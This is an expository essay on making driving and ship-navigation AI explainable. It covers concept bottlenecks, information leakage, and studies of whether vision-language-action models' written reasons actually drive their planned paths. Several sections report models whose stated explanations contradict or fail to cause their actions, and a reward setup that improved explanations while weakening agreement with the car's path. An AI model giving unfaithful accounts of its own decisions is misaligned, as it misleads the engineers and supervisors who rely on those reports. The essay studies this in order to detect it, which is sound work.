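Engineers can build a "stopped car" feature into a network instead of searching for one after training. They add a concept layer, train each of its units to represent one named concept, and route every decision through those units.

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes it as two networks in a row. The first, g, turns the input x into a list of concept scores ĉ, each between 0 and 1. The second, f, turns those scores into the decision ŷ:

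ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Each training example needs the correct decision y and a yes or no for every concept, c. Training minimises

L_task(ŷ, y) + λ × L_concept(ĉ, c)

where λ sets how much mistakes about concepts count. Engineers can train both networks together on this sum, or first train g on the concepts alone and then train f on its scores.

Suppose a car has scores for "stopped vehicle" and "red light", and

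brake = min(1, stopped vehicle + red light)

With scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the car brakes at 90% of full force. If an engineer sets the first score to 0 and runs the second network again, the braking falls to 10%. This edit, called a concept intervention, serves the same purpose as changing a feature inside an ordinary network, but the engineer doesn't have to find the feature's direction first.

Prototype networks explain a decision by pointing to examples instead of concepts. The network stores the activations p_j of selected training scenes and compares them with the activations h of the new scene. A typical measure of similarity is

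s_j = exp(−‖h − p_j‖²)

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A weighted sum of the similarities gives the decision. If the new scene is at a squared distance of 0.1 from one in which the driver stopped behind a parked van, and 2 from one in which the driver carried on past an empty kerb, the similarities are 0.90 and 0.14, and the car stops.

An engineer can look at the two stored scenes, and nobody has to label concepts. But the method compares activations rather than features a person would notice. The new scene may be close to the parked-van scene because of the van or because both roads are wet, and the stored image looks equally convincing in both cases.

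### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Researchers at MIT and Motional, which develops automated cars, have tested a concept layer in a real car. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which a team led by Eoin Kenny published in *Nature* in September 2026. The detailed figures below come from an early version of the work.

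The team started from an experimental Motional planner that scores candidate paths, and replaced only its last step. The new planner works like this:

1. A generator proposes 146 paths. Simple rules produce 143 smooth ones along the route, and a traffic-forecasting network adds three.
2. An encoder combines each path with the scene into a list of activations, z_i.
3. A concept classifier C turns z_i into concept scores.
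4. A new reward model R′ gives the path a score based on its concept scores, and the car follows the path with the highest score.

In the original planner, a reward model R scored the activations z_i directly. The team replaced R(z_i) with R′(C(z_i)) and froze the first two steps, so training adjusted only C and R′.

Training had two targets. C had to match human labels for the concepts, and R′ had to pick the path that the original planner had picked. The total loss was the average of the two:

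L = ½ (L_concept + L_trajectory)

One version of the planner used eight concepts: turning left, turning right, going straight, slow, stopped, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, and within three metres of another vehicle. Another used ten, including pedestrian, cyclist, traffic light and stop sign. Several of these concepts describe the car's own movement, and citing "stopped" does not explain why a car stopped. The useful explanations come from the concepts that describe the car's surroundings.

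CW-Net combines a probe, C, with a surrogate, R′. Engineers otherwise apply these methods from outside to a finished network. R′ learns to copy the original planner's choices, and it matched them about 95% of the time. C and R′ then drive the car, so the objection that a surrogate explains only itself, not the system in control, does not apply.

The replacement drove almost as well as the original planner. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, puts the difference at under 1%. But in simulations that began from a standstill, each planner avoided at-fault collisions in only about 80% of scenes. Tomov, who works at Motional and co-led the research, says the team chose an older planner with "notable gaps" that CW-Net could help explain. No one yet knows whether ten or so concepts would be enough for a planner good enough to sell.

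### A cone, a cyclist and some parked cars

The team drove the car on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept scores on a display. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display had shown "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle.

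This resembles the earlier invented example of two cars that brake at a cone. Removing the cone proved that the driver's explanation was wrong, but not that the display's was right, because something else in the scene could have stopped the car. To check the display's explanation, an engineer could lower the "stopped vehicle" score by hand and see whether the car drove on. Tomov's account does not mention such a test, though the design makes it easy.

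In another test, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the planner's cyclist concept was barely active. The safety driver became more careful around the cyclist. Later analysis showed that a separate safety system had braked and that the planner had not based its decision on the cyclist. In an ordinary test, this would have counted as a success for the planner.

The warning was correct, but the evidence for it was weak. On held-out data, the cyclist score picked up only 42% of the cases that people had labelled as close to a cyclist, so it was usually low even when a cyclist was close. The planner could also have responded to a cyclist through another score, such as the one for a nearby vehicle, and only the later analysis established that it had not.

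The car also stopped near parked cars, with "close to another vehicle" as the explanation. This explanation is plausible but unreliable, because the classifier was strongly biased towards that concept. When it reported a vehicle within three metres, it was right only 10% of the time, so the display might well have shown the same concept if the car had stopped for another reason.

### The online study

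To test whether the explanations would help people other than the safety drivers, the team showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half received CW-Net's explanation, while the others read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken belief.

Average agreement with the mistaken belief was 5.46 without the explanations and 3.37 with them. This large difference appeared for all three events, and was greatest for the cyclist and smallest for the parked cars. But 3.37 is only a little below the midpoint of 4, so people who had seen the explanations were, on average, closer to undecided than to rejecting the belief.

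The study measured whether people gave up a wrong belief, not whether they adopted the right one or could predict the car's next move. The team did not ask about the right belief because the explanation practically stated it. But any confident explanation that names a different cause might lower agreement with the wrong belief, whether or not the explanation is true.

A fourth video suggests that this problem is real. In it, the car braked for no visible reason, and the explanation again pointed to a stopped vehicle. The researchers later found that the path generator had failed and that the concept had not caused the braking. They left this event out of their main results, but the false explanation had also produced a statistically significant shift in people's ratings, so the ratings did not distinguish faithful explanations from false ones.

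### What "causally faithful" covers

Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final decision depends only on the concepts, and says that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This is right for the choice between candidate paths, because nothing in the scene can affect R′ except through the concept scores. Some other concept models also pass information from the input directly to the decision, bypassing the concepts. The team also built a simpler version in which the original planner drives and the classifier only runs alongside it, so the displayed scores have no effect on the car.

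The claim is too strong if applied to the whole car, and the team's own tests contain two counterexamples. In the fourth video, the fault was in the generator, which comes before the concepts. In the case with the cyclist, a safety system outside the planner applied the brakes. An accident investigator would need logs from the generator and the safety system as well as the concept scores, which show only how the planner ranked the paths it had.

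Even within that step, the scores may not mean what their labels suggest. On average across the concepts, the classifier detected a concept in 77% of the cases where it was present (recall), but only 23% of its detections were correct (precision). Rare concepts lower the average precision, which was 73% for "slow", 20% for "approaching stopped vehicle" and 3% for "pedestrian".

An explanation can be faithful even when the classifier's precision is low. If the classifier wrongly reports a stopped vehicle and the car brakes as a result, the report still correctly explains why the car braked. This seems to have happened in the cone test. The team adds that poor recognition of a concept can also be informative, since it may show that the planner never learned to distinguish cyclists, for example, from other things.

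Four out of five of the classifier's reports of a stopped vehicle were false, yet the car's choices still matched the original planner's about 95% of the time, so the car cannot have been braking at every report. R′ must have used the other concepts, or the exact size of the score, to tell which reports to act on. If it used the exact size, the score contains information that the name "approaching stopped vehicle" leaves out.

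A simple count suggests that the exact sizes of the scores matter. If every score were a plain yes or no, the eight concepts would allow only 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, from three options for steering, two for speed and two for each of the other three concepts. The planner has 146 paths to choose from, so many would have identical scores and R′ could not choose between them. Some of the finer detail may be harmless, for example if a higher score for "close" means that the other vehicle is closer, but the rest could represent anything.

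### How extra information gets into a score

Researchers call it leakage when a concept's score carries information that does not belong to the concept. Suppose a "pedestrian" unit outputs 0.9 when a pedestrian is present, 0.1 on an empty dry road and 0.3 on an empty wet road. The concept loss penalises the 0.3 only slightly, since it still counts as a no. The second network can then learn to slow down whenever the score is above 0.2, which includes empty wet roads.

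| Scene | "Pedestrian" score | Label on the display | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, nobody there | 0.1 | No pedestrian | Drives on |
| Wet road, nobody there | 0.3 | No pedestrian | Slows down |
| Pedestrian in the road | 0.9 | Pedestrian | Slows down |

On the wet road, the display shows no reason for slowing. If an engineer sets the possible-pedestrian score to 0, the car speeds up again. This test correctly identifies the unit that caused the slowing, but it cannot show that the unit also represents a wet road. The engineer could therefore conclude, wrongly, that the car had slowed for a possible pedestrian.

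Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a model's concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. They built a model to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Neither concept applied to any remaining digit, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

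The scores differed because some digits look more like a 4 than others do. A score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between yes and no, and that distance helps identify the digit. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept network first, without any information about odd and even, so leakage can occur even when the two networks are not trained together.

Joint training makes the problem worse, particularly when a concept is missing. In a second experiment, the correct answer was yes if at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concept units for only two of them. If those units held only true yes-or-no values, the answer would be certain when they agreed and equally likely to be yes or no when they differed. That would give a score of 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 because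 it had encoded the third quantity in the units for the other two.

Giving the model a spare unit for the missing concept did not reliably help, because the unit often failed to learn the concept. CW-Net also trains its two targets together, with a list of concepts that leaves out most of what can happen on a road. Mahinpei and colleagues found the most leakage under these conditions.

Engineers can measure the problem. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as

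I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here H is the uncertainty about the decision y. The first term is the uncertainty left when you know only the yes-or-no concepts c, and the second is the uncertainty left when you also know the exact scores ĉ. In the wet-road example, you can't tell from "no pedestrian" whether the car will slow down, but you can once you also know the exact score.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concepts can leak, and proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the task. If these concepts' predicted scores predict the answer better than their true labels do, the scores must carry information beyond the concepts themselves.

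One way to reduce leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before the decision, which removes the information in the exact score. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) states that a model built this way cannot leak "by definition", provided that the concept network learns separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about the data. If a "pedestrian" unit outputs 1 on every wet road, the car can still respond to wet roads through it. Rounding would also leave many of CW-Net's 146 paths tied.

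Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Nobody can list every concept a task needs, and a model limited to the listed ones loses accuracy. A car with CW-Net's ten concepts and no leakage could not respond to a sofa in the road. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts leakage as "benign" if the model still gives the right answer when a person supplies the correct concepts.

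That is a good argument about how to build a model that works, and a passenger would rather have the car that avoids the sofa. It is less help to an engineer who wants to know why the car swerved, because the sofa has no label and may have influenced the decision through the pedestrian score. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that people cannot fully reconstruct such a model's reasoning from its scores, but replies that an incomplete list of concepts can never fully explain any model's decisions. Still, a wrong label is worse for the engineer than a missing explanation, because it gives no reason to keep looking.

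### UniAD's forecasts of traffic

Other planners expose forecasts instead of concept scores. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which Guan and colleagues describe as a turning point because it organised all the earlier steps around the final plan. UniAD builds an internal overhead view of the scene from camera images. It uses this view to track road users, map the road, and predict both several possible paths for each road user and which cells of a grid they will occupy over the next few seconds. Engineers can inspect all of these outputs.

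UniAD plans in two stages. The first produces a draft path τ̂ from activations that represent the car itself, the route command and the overhead view. The second adjusts the draft by finding the path τ that minimises

λ₁ ‖τ − τ̂‖² + λ₂ Σ_t D(τ_t, Ô_t)

The first term keeps the path close to the draft. In the second, Ô_t is the predicted occupancy at time t, and D is a penalty for passing near occupied cells.

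The second stage is easy to explain. If the final path bends further left than the draft, cells in the occupancy grid caused the bend, and deleting them would undo it. The adjustment cut the share of paths that hit something within three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%, though it also moved the paths slightly further from the human driver's.

The draft path is much harder to explain because it draws directly on the overhead view, which contains more information than UniAD displays. Hu and colleagues present a case in which tracking missed some objects but the planned path remained reasonable. They rightly count this as a strength for driving, but it also means that the path, as with VAD, need not depend on the objects on the screen.

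Training on all the extra tasks lowered the average collision rate to 0.43%, compared with 0.77% for a version trained only to plan. But the tasks could have helped by improving the shared overhead view, even if the planner didn't use any particular forecast.

### SafeDrive's score for every vehicle

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDrive*, tie the displayed results more closely to the decision. Their planner starts with 256 typical paths and keeps the 128 most promising. For each one, it predicts how the surrounding traffic would move if the car took that path. It then estimates the probability p_i(h) that the car avoids a collision with vehicle i at time step h, and multiplies these probabilities over all vehicles and steps:

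P = Π_i Π_h p_i(h)

A similar score estimates whether the car stays on the road at each moment. An engineer can therefore see, for example, that the planner gave a path a low score because of the white van two seconds ahead.

The individual factors matter because the product alone can mislead. In heavy traffic, many small risks can lower it more than one serious conflict would. With 20 vehicles and eight time steps, there are 160 factors. If each is 0.99, the product is about 0.20, whereas a path with one serious conflict at 0.5 and no other risk has a product of 0.5.

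Two experiments give reasonable evidence that the planner uses these scores. Adding the vehicle-by-vehicle score to a version with only an overall safety score raised the no-collision measure on NAVSIM from 99.2 to 99.5 out of 100, and the complete planner had 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes. Kim and colleagues also replaced the part of the network that builds the overhead view with one better suited to detecting objects. Their planner's NAVSIM score rose from 89.6 to 91.6, while that of a rival planner, DiffusionDrive, rose only from 88.3 to 88.6. They conclude that DiffusionDrive's detections do not directly influence its path. The new part changed more than the detections, so this result is only suggestive.

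SafeDrive's planner rates each path by adding the logarithms of its scores for safety, progress, comfort and imitation, each with its own weight. The imitation score estimates how closely the path resembles human driving. The Next Web's *A Korean AI model scores every possible driving path for safety* correctly reports that the model leaves an auditable decision trail, but its statement that the model "selects the safest one" leaves out the other scores. The article also reports that the team is working with Korean companies to test SafeDrive in real vehicles.

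Suppose two paths differ only in these two scores, with equal weights:

| Path | No-collision score | Imitation score | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | −1.71 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | −1.20 |

The planner would choose B, although it estimates that A is safer. The record would correctly show that the imitation score determined this choice, but not why the network rated B as more human-like.

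A vehicle's score may also reflect more than the vehicle named in its label. SafeDrive's network exchanges information among all the vehicles in the scene before it calculates the scores, so a low score for the van could partly reflect a cyclist beside it. This would be leakage between two objects rather than two concepts.

The most serious gap is anything the planner fails to list. In one failure Kim and colleagues describe, the car hit a person stepping out of a stopped vehicle. The door had begun to open, but the planner did not anticipate that someone would emerge. The car's path was clear of the vehicle itself, so good scores for that path would not have revealed the danger. Kim and colleagues call the scores "proxy measures" that come from the model's own predictions, not guarantees of safety. In closed-loop simulation, the planner completed 42.4% of routes in time and without an infraction,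 which was the best result in their comparison but far from reliable.

### The Osaka ship model's danger ratings

At sea, a controller can receive a separate list of numbers for each nearby vessel, which makes it possible to keep their influences apart. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, did this at Osaka Metropolitan University with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It has two networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates the total future reward Q of taking action a. They built the critic as a sum:

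Q = Q_route(s_route, a) + Σ_i Q_ship(s_i, a)

The first term receives only data about the next waypoint. Each of the others receives data about one ship, such as its distance, its relative speed and how close it will come if both vessels hold their course. A lower value for a ship means greater danger, so an officer's display can colour each ship by its value.

This structure prevents one kind of leakage. The rating for one ship cannot contain information about another, because that part of the critic never receives it. But because it rates each ship separately, the critic cannot represent danger that arises from a combination of ships. For example, if one ship blocks the escape route from a second, the situation is worse than the two separate encounters added together.

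A larger problem is that the ratings come from the critic network, while the actor network steers the ship. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, so the two should usually agree. But nothing guarantees that they will agree in an unfamiliar encounter, when an officer would most need the explanation. In this respect, the ship model resembles the version of CW-Net whose concept classifier only runs alongside the planner.

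Yoshioka and Hashimoto also wanted to show what a manoeuvre was for. They compared each term's value for the chosen rudder angle with its value for going straight ahead:

priority = Q(s, a) − Q(s, 0)

In one simulated encounter, the ship turned right after 600 seconds and the priority given to avoiding collisions rose. At 750 seconds it turned left, the priority given to the waypoint rose, and the priority given to avoiding collisions fell. An officer could read this as a turn to avoid traffic followed by a return to the route despite some added risk.

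They acknowledge that such a reading may not match what the controller is doing, so they tried a second method based on the actor itself, giving it an attention weight for each ship. Because the weights have to add up to 1, some ship always receives attention, even when none is dangerous. Once the vessel had avoided every collision, a ship it no longer needed to avoid received almost all the attention. They therefore multiplied each ship's attention weight by its danger rating.

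Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) quotes Hashimoto as saying that explanations like these can earn the trust of maritime workers. Despite the title, the experiments involved no seafarers, only simulations with up to six other ships. The reward covered avoiding a zone around the vessel and heading for the waypoint but had no separate term for the collision regulations, so an officer cannot tell from the ratings whether a turn is legal.

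When Yoshioka and Hashimoto applied both methods to the same encounter, the results followed a similar trend at around 600 seconds but diverged between 200 and 500 seconds. During those five minutes, an officer shown both results would have seen two different explanations of the steering.

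## Vehicles that explain themselves in words

Anyone can understand an explanation like "slowing down for the cyclist ahead", whereas a ship's officer has to learn what a danger rating means. Driving systems produce such sentences in three ways. A separate network can describe what the car is doing, a language model can answer questions about the scene or the planner, or the driving model can write out its reasons before it plans a path. A true explanation requires information about what caused the path, and the three designs differ in how much of this information they have.

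### A captioner beside the controller

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues added a captioner to a steering network much like Kim and Canny's attention-based one. They trained the captioner on BDD-X, which NVIDIA's 2025 paper on its driving model, *Alpamayo-R1*, describes as a small set of human-written explanations. The people who wrote them watched videos of the driving and had to guess the driver's reasons.

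A captioner trained this way learns what a person would say about a scene. If a car braked near a cone because its controller had detected a stopped vehicle in a shadow, the captioner would probably write that the car was slowing for the cone. To tie the sentences to the controller, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained the captioner to attend to the same parts of the image as the steering network. This gives the captioner some information about which parts the controller attended to, but not what it detected there. The method also has the weaknesses of attention maps.

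### Answering questions

LingoQA is a collection of questions and answers about driving videos. DriveLM links its questions in a graph, so that answers about objects lead to answers about what those objects will do, and then to what the car should do. Unlike heatmaps, models trained on such data can answer follow-up questions.

Researchers usually score the answers against reference answers. *Alpamayo-R1* reports LingoQA scores of 66.2% for Cosmos-Reason, the language model it builds on, and 59.6% for the general-purpose GPT-4V. These scores measure how well a model understands traffic. If a different network is driving, the model's answer to "why did we stop?" is an informed guess about that network's decision.

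Hint-AD, a system from 2024, ties its explanations more closely to the planner by giving the language model the planner's intermediate outputs, such as tracked objects and forecasts. If the planner detected a stopped car where there was only a shadow, the explanation could therefore include that detection. It still would not show whether the planned path depended on the detection, and in the planner VAD, for example, the path mostly did not depend on such detections.

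### Writing the reasons before the path

A vision-language-action model produces both text and a path. Waymo's research model EMMA writes even the path's coordinates as text. SimLingo drives well in simulation, but *Alpamayo-R1* counts it among the models that mostly react without explicit reasoning. In *CausalDriveBench*, SimLingo correctly answered 34.0% of questions about cause and effect, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. However, the questions were about real street scenes, and SimLingo had learned to drive in a simulator.

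NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes a short explanation, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck", and then plans about six seconds of driving. By August 2026, NVIDIA's *LLM Info* listed three models in the Alpamayo family: 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super. The largest also answers questions about its camera images and writes labels for training data. NVIDIA advertises the explanations as a way to move beyond "black-box" path planning.

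In symbols, the model first draws a text c and then a path a:

c ~ p(c | x), then a ~ p(a | c, x)

where x is everything else it receives, including the camera images and the car's recent motion. In Alpamayo-R1, a language model writes c, and a smaller network called the action expert produces a. The action expert starts with random values for acceleration and curvature and refines them in five steps:

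a ← a + 0.2 × v(a, x, c)

Here v is the correction the network calculates at each step. The network has access to the language model's stored activations for the images and motion as well as for the text. The main difference from a concept layer is that the path can respond to the scene without going through the words. The action expert could learn to ignore c completely, and the model would still print a sensible reason before every manoeuvre.

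### Where the reasons come from

The model learns to write reasons from examples, and somebody has to write those first. NVIDIA's labelling procedure works on recordings of human driving:

1. Find the moment of a decision, for instance half a second before the car starts to slow.
2. List what could have caused the decision, using only the two seconds of video before that moment.
3. Choose the decision from a fixed list of seven options for speed and eight for lateral movement, using the following six seconds to see what the driver did.
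4. Write a sentence that links the causes to the decision.

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. NVIDIA wants people to verify the labels for about a tenth of the data, and uses models such as GPT-5 to write labels on a larger scale. Limiting step 2 to the past fixes a fault in some older datasets, whose explanations cite events that had not happened yet. On a test of cause and effect graded by GPT-5, the structured explanations scored 132.8% higher than free-form ones. GPT-5's grades agreed with human grades 92% of the time.

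But the labels still explain why a human driver acted, as reconstructed by someone who already knows what happened next. NVIDIA, for example, tells annotators that if the car stops in a queue at a red light, they should name the stopped car ahead as the cause, not the light. This is a reasonable description of a human driver's immediate reason. But a network that had learned to stop only for stopped cars would produce the same explanation, so an engineer who repeatedly read "stopping for the vehicle ahead" would have no hint that the network ignored traffic lights.

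### Rewarding agreement between text and path

A model that imitates these examples learns to produce likely text and likely paths, but the two may not match. NVIDIA therefore trains it further with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model produces several pairs of text and path, and training favours the pairs that receive more reward than the others.

A larger reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. To check that the text agrees with the path, a program converts the path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" and extracts the intended behaviour from the text. It gives a reward of 1 if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if it cannot interpret the text. A third reward scores the path on closeness to the human driver's path, collisions and jerkiness.

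NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Text grade (0–5) | Agreement | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for text and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for text, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

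The second row is the worrying one, because rewarding only good explanations made them much better but made the car's actions less likely to match them.

The agreement reward fixed this, but training can increase that reward in two ways. The model can learn to make its path follow the text, or to write text that better predicts the path it would have taken anyway. Both receive the same reward, but the text is a cause of the path only in the first case.

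Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, prove a version of this point. They divide the explanation into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and train a critic to check five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to decision, justification to path, and decision to path. An explanation counts as consistent only if every link holds. With a perfect critic, any model whose path came from its explanation would pass, but so could a model that computed the path separately. Training with their critic improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% compared with the standard alignment method. It also made the model respond 1.6 times as strongly to rare hazards edited into the images. The second result is more interesting because the critic did not directly reward it.

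*Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) makes the check easier by having the model fill in fixed fields, which a rule can compare with the chosen action. This avoids having to interpret free text, but a model can still earn the reward in either of the two ways.

### When the text misdescribes the scene

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 explanations from Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, without looking at the paths, and judged 50 unreliable. Of those, 43 made a claim about the scene that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle in the next lane was directly ahead. Seven proposed something unsafe, six did not make sense, and some failed in two ways.

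The explanations were better for routine driving. Yu and colleagues accepted 40 of 52 explanations about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, where the model has to work out which lanes exist and whether there is a gap. They chose the scenes for variety, so the error rate of a third in their sample is not the rate on an ordinary drive. One person labelled most of the data, but after a practice set, a second person labelled ten of the same pairs and agreed on nine.

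A false description can still be faithful if the planner made the same mistake, as with CW-Net's false report of a stopped vehicle near the cone. The engineer has to test whether the same error affected both the text and the path.

### When the text and the path disagree

Yu and colleagues then compared each of the 100 explanations they had accepted with the planned path. In 26 cases, the path did not match the explanation. This is a high rate for a model that, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026), NVIDIA had trained specifically to improve this match.

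Manalu and colleagues report a much worse result. For every explanation that mentioned going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. The path matched the explanation in 71 of 155 cases for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about as often as expected by chance. For AutoVLA, a research model that generates its path in the same sequence as its text, the two matched in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another.

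Part of this difference probably comes from the measurement. On a road that curves to the right, a car can nudge left to pass a parked truck and still end up several metres to the right of where it was pointing. Yu and colleagues solved this problem by measuring the path relative to the lane, but Manalu and colleagues used the raw end point. That test suits AutoVLA better, since its "left" and "right" paths typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions. The hand-checked figure of 26 in 100 is a better guide to how often Alpamayo 1.5 contradicts itself, at least when its description of the scene is right.

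### When the text is right but has no influence

Even if the text describes the scene correctly and matches the path, the path might have been the same without the text. To test this, researchers keep the scene x fixed, change the text c and check whether the path a changes.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained a series of models on about 50,000 driving scenes. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons in the training data after being shown the path the driver went on to take. The researchers trained some models without these reasons, without camera images, or without information about the car's motion and route. In a further test, they replaced the decision stated in the full model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model generate the path.

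| Model | Score on recordings | Score when driving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasons | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasons and no cameras | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasons and cameras, but no motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
| Full model, stated decision replaced | 92.39 | 92.17 |

Replacing the decision barely changed the score, but removing the cameras barely changed it either, so these scenes, scored over three seconds, rarely required camera images of the road. A sentence about the road can hardly affect the score on such a test. The result resembles that of the blind planner on nuScenes, and it is better evidence that the models used the car's motion as a shortcut than that written reasons never affect a path.

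The result of a second experiment by Song and colleagues is harder to explain away. They mirrored the record of the car's past movement, so that a leftward drift became a rightward one. In every case they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for going left, but the path went right.

Manalu and colleagues ran the most careful test so far, on four released models. They measured how far the path moved when they changed what the text said, and subtracted how far it moved when they only reworded it. Without that control, a model that reacts to any unfamiliar wording would seem to be responding to the meaning. The table gives the extra movement in metres, averaged along the path. For scale, the last row gives the movement after blanking the cameras.

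| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Text replaced with dots | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION depended mostly on whether text was present and much less on its meaning. This is unsurprising for ORION, whose planner receives a summary from the language model instead of the written words. The meaning did matter in Alpamayo 1.5, where rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by an extra 2.09 metres.

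Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had no more effect than rewording it. The two results are consistent if the cameras and the text normally indicate the same path, so either alone is enough, as with the pedestrian and the brake lights. An engineer who tested the model only by deleting its text would wrongly conclude that the text had no influence.

Manalu and colleagues call the link weak because even the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a strict standard, because a car that nudges left instead of right around an obstacle may need to move by only a metre or so, and nobody knows how far the path would have moved if it had fully followed the altered text. On the other hand, an explanation that contradicts the images is unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to it differently than to its own text.

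Other studies of Alpamayo 1.5 disagree. CausalDriveBench replaced the model's reasoning with several contradictory versions and the path did not change at all, but the test used only one scene. According to Yu and colleagues, *VLADriveBench* found that the text affects the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of ORION. Those tests ran in the CARLA simulator, whose graphics differ from the real footage Alpamayo was trained on. *VLADriveBench* itself warns that this difference probably weakened the model's vision, which would make the text seem more influential than it is on a real road.

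I can't give a single answer for all these models, but for Alpamayo 1.5 the evidence suggests a real but limited influence, which may grow when the images are hard to interpret.

 

### Whether the words are worth having

The main argument for explanations in words is that people need no training to read them. A passenger who reads "stopping for the red light" can look up and check whether the light is red. But this only confirms that the explanation describes the scene correctly. It doesn't show that the red light caused the car to stop.

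Engineers can also question a model that explains itself in words. After a needless stop, they could ask whether the car would have driven on without the parked van. But the answer is only another output, and a model that answers well does not necessarily plan accordingly. Across the 13 models in CausalDriveBench, the accuracy of the answers had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (−0.1). Editing the van out of the images and rerunning the planner gives a more trustworthy answer, although the model's reply may suggest which object to remove first.

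One objection to written reasoning is that it takes time. Alpamayo-R1 needs 99 milliseconds to produce a path, and spends 70 of them writing roughly 40 tokens (words or parts of words). At 15 metres per second, the car travels about a metre while the model writes. NVIDIA says the total is within the usual limit of 100 milliseconds, and suggests that future models could write reasons only in difficult or dangerous situations. There would then be no written explanation for a crash in a scene that the model had wrongly treated as easy. *LaST-VLA* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning can make planning worse in some scenes, and moves the reasoning into the network's activations, where engineers would again need probes to read it.

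Another objection is that the training labels are explanations written afterwards, so the model learns to rationalise. This is a good reason to distrust the text until someone has tested it, but text learned this way can still affect the path. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on such labels, and changing the meaning of its text still changed its path. Training can also improve the path without improving the text. When Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of explanations from before and after reinforcement learning, the later model often planned better even where its explanation was unchanged or worse.

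The most serious objection is that fluent text encourages unwarranted trust. Yu and colleagues partly answer this by treating the text as a promise and having a program check whether the path keeps it. The check works even if the text had no influence on the path. Where they had accepted the explanation, 27% of the paths that broke the promise were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that kept it. Their best monitor gives a language model the text and the path's position relative to the lane. Depending on the language model, its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.65 and 0.82. When the model was given raw coordinates instead, the range was 0.56 to 0.62.

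False alarms were still common, and two of the nine unsafe paths did exactly what the text had said they would.

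## What supervisors do with explanations

A program can check whether a planned path matches a model's written reasons, but a supervisor still has to decide whether to take over from the controller. An explanation helps if it improves that decision. Researchers usually study how explanations affect situation awareness, trust and workload.

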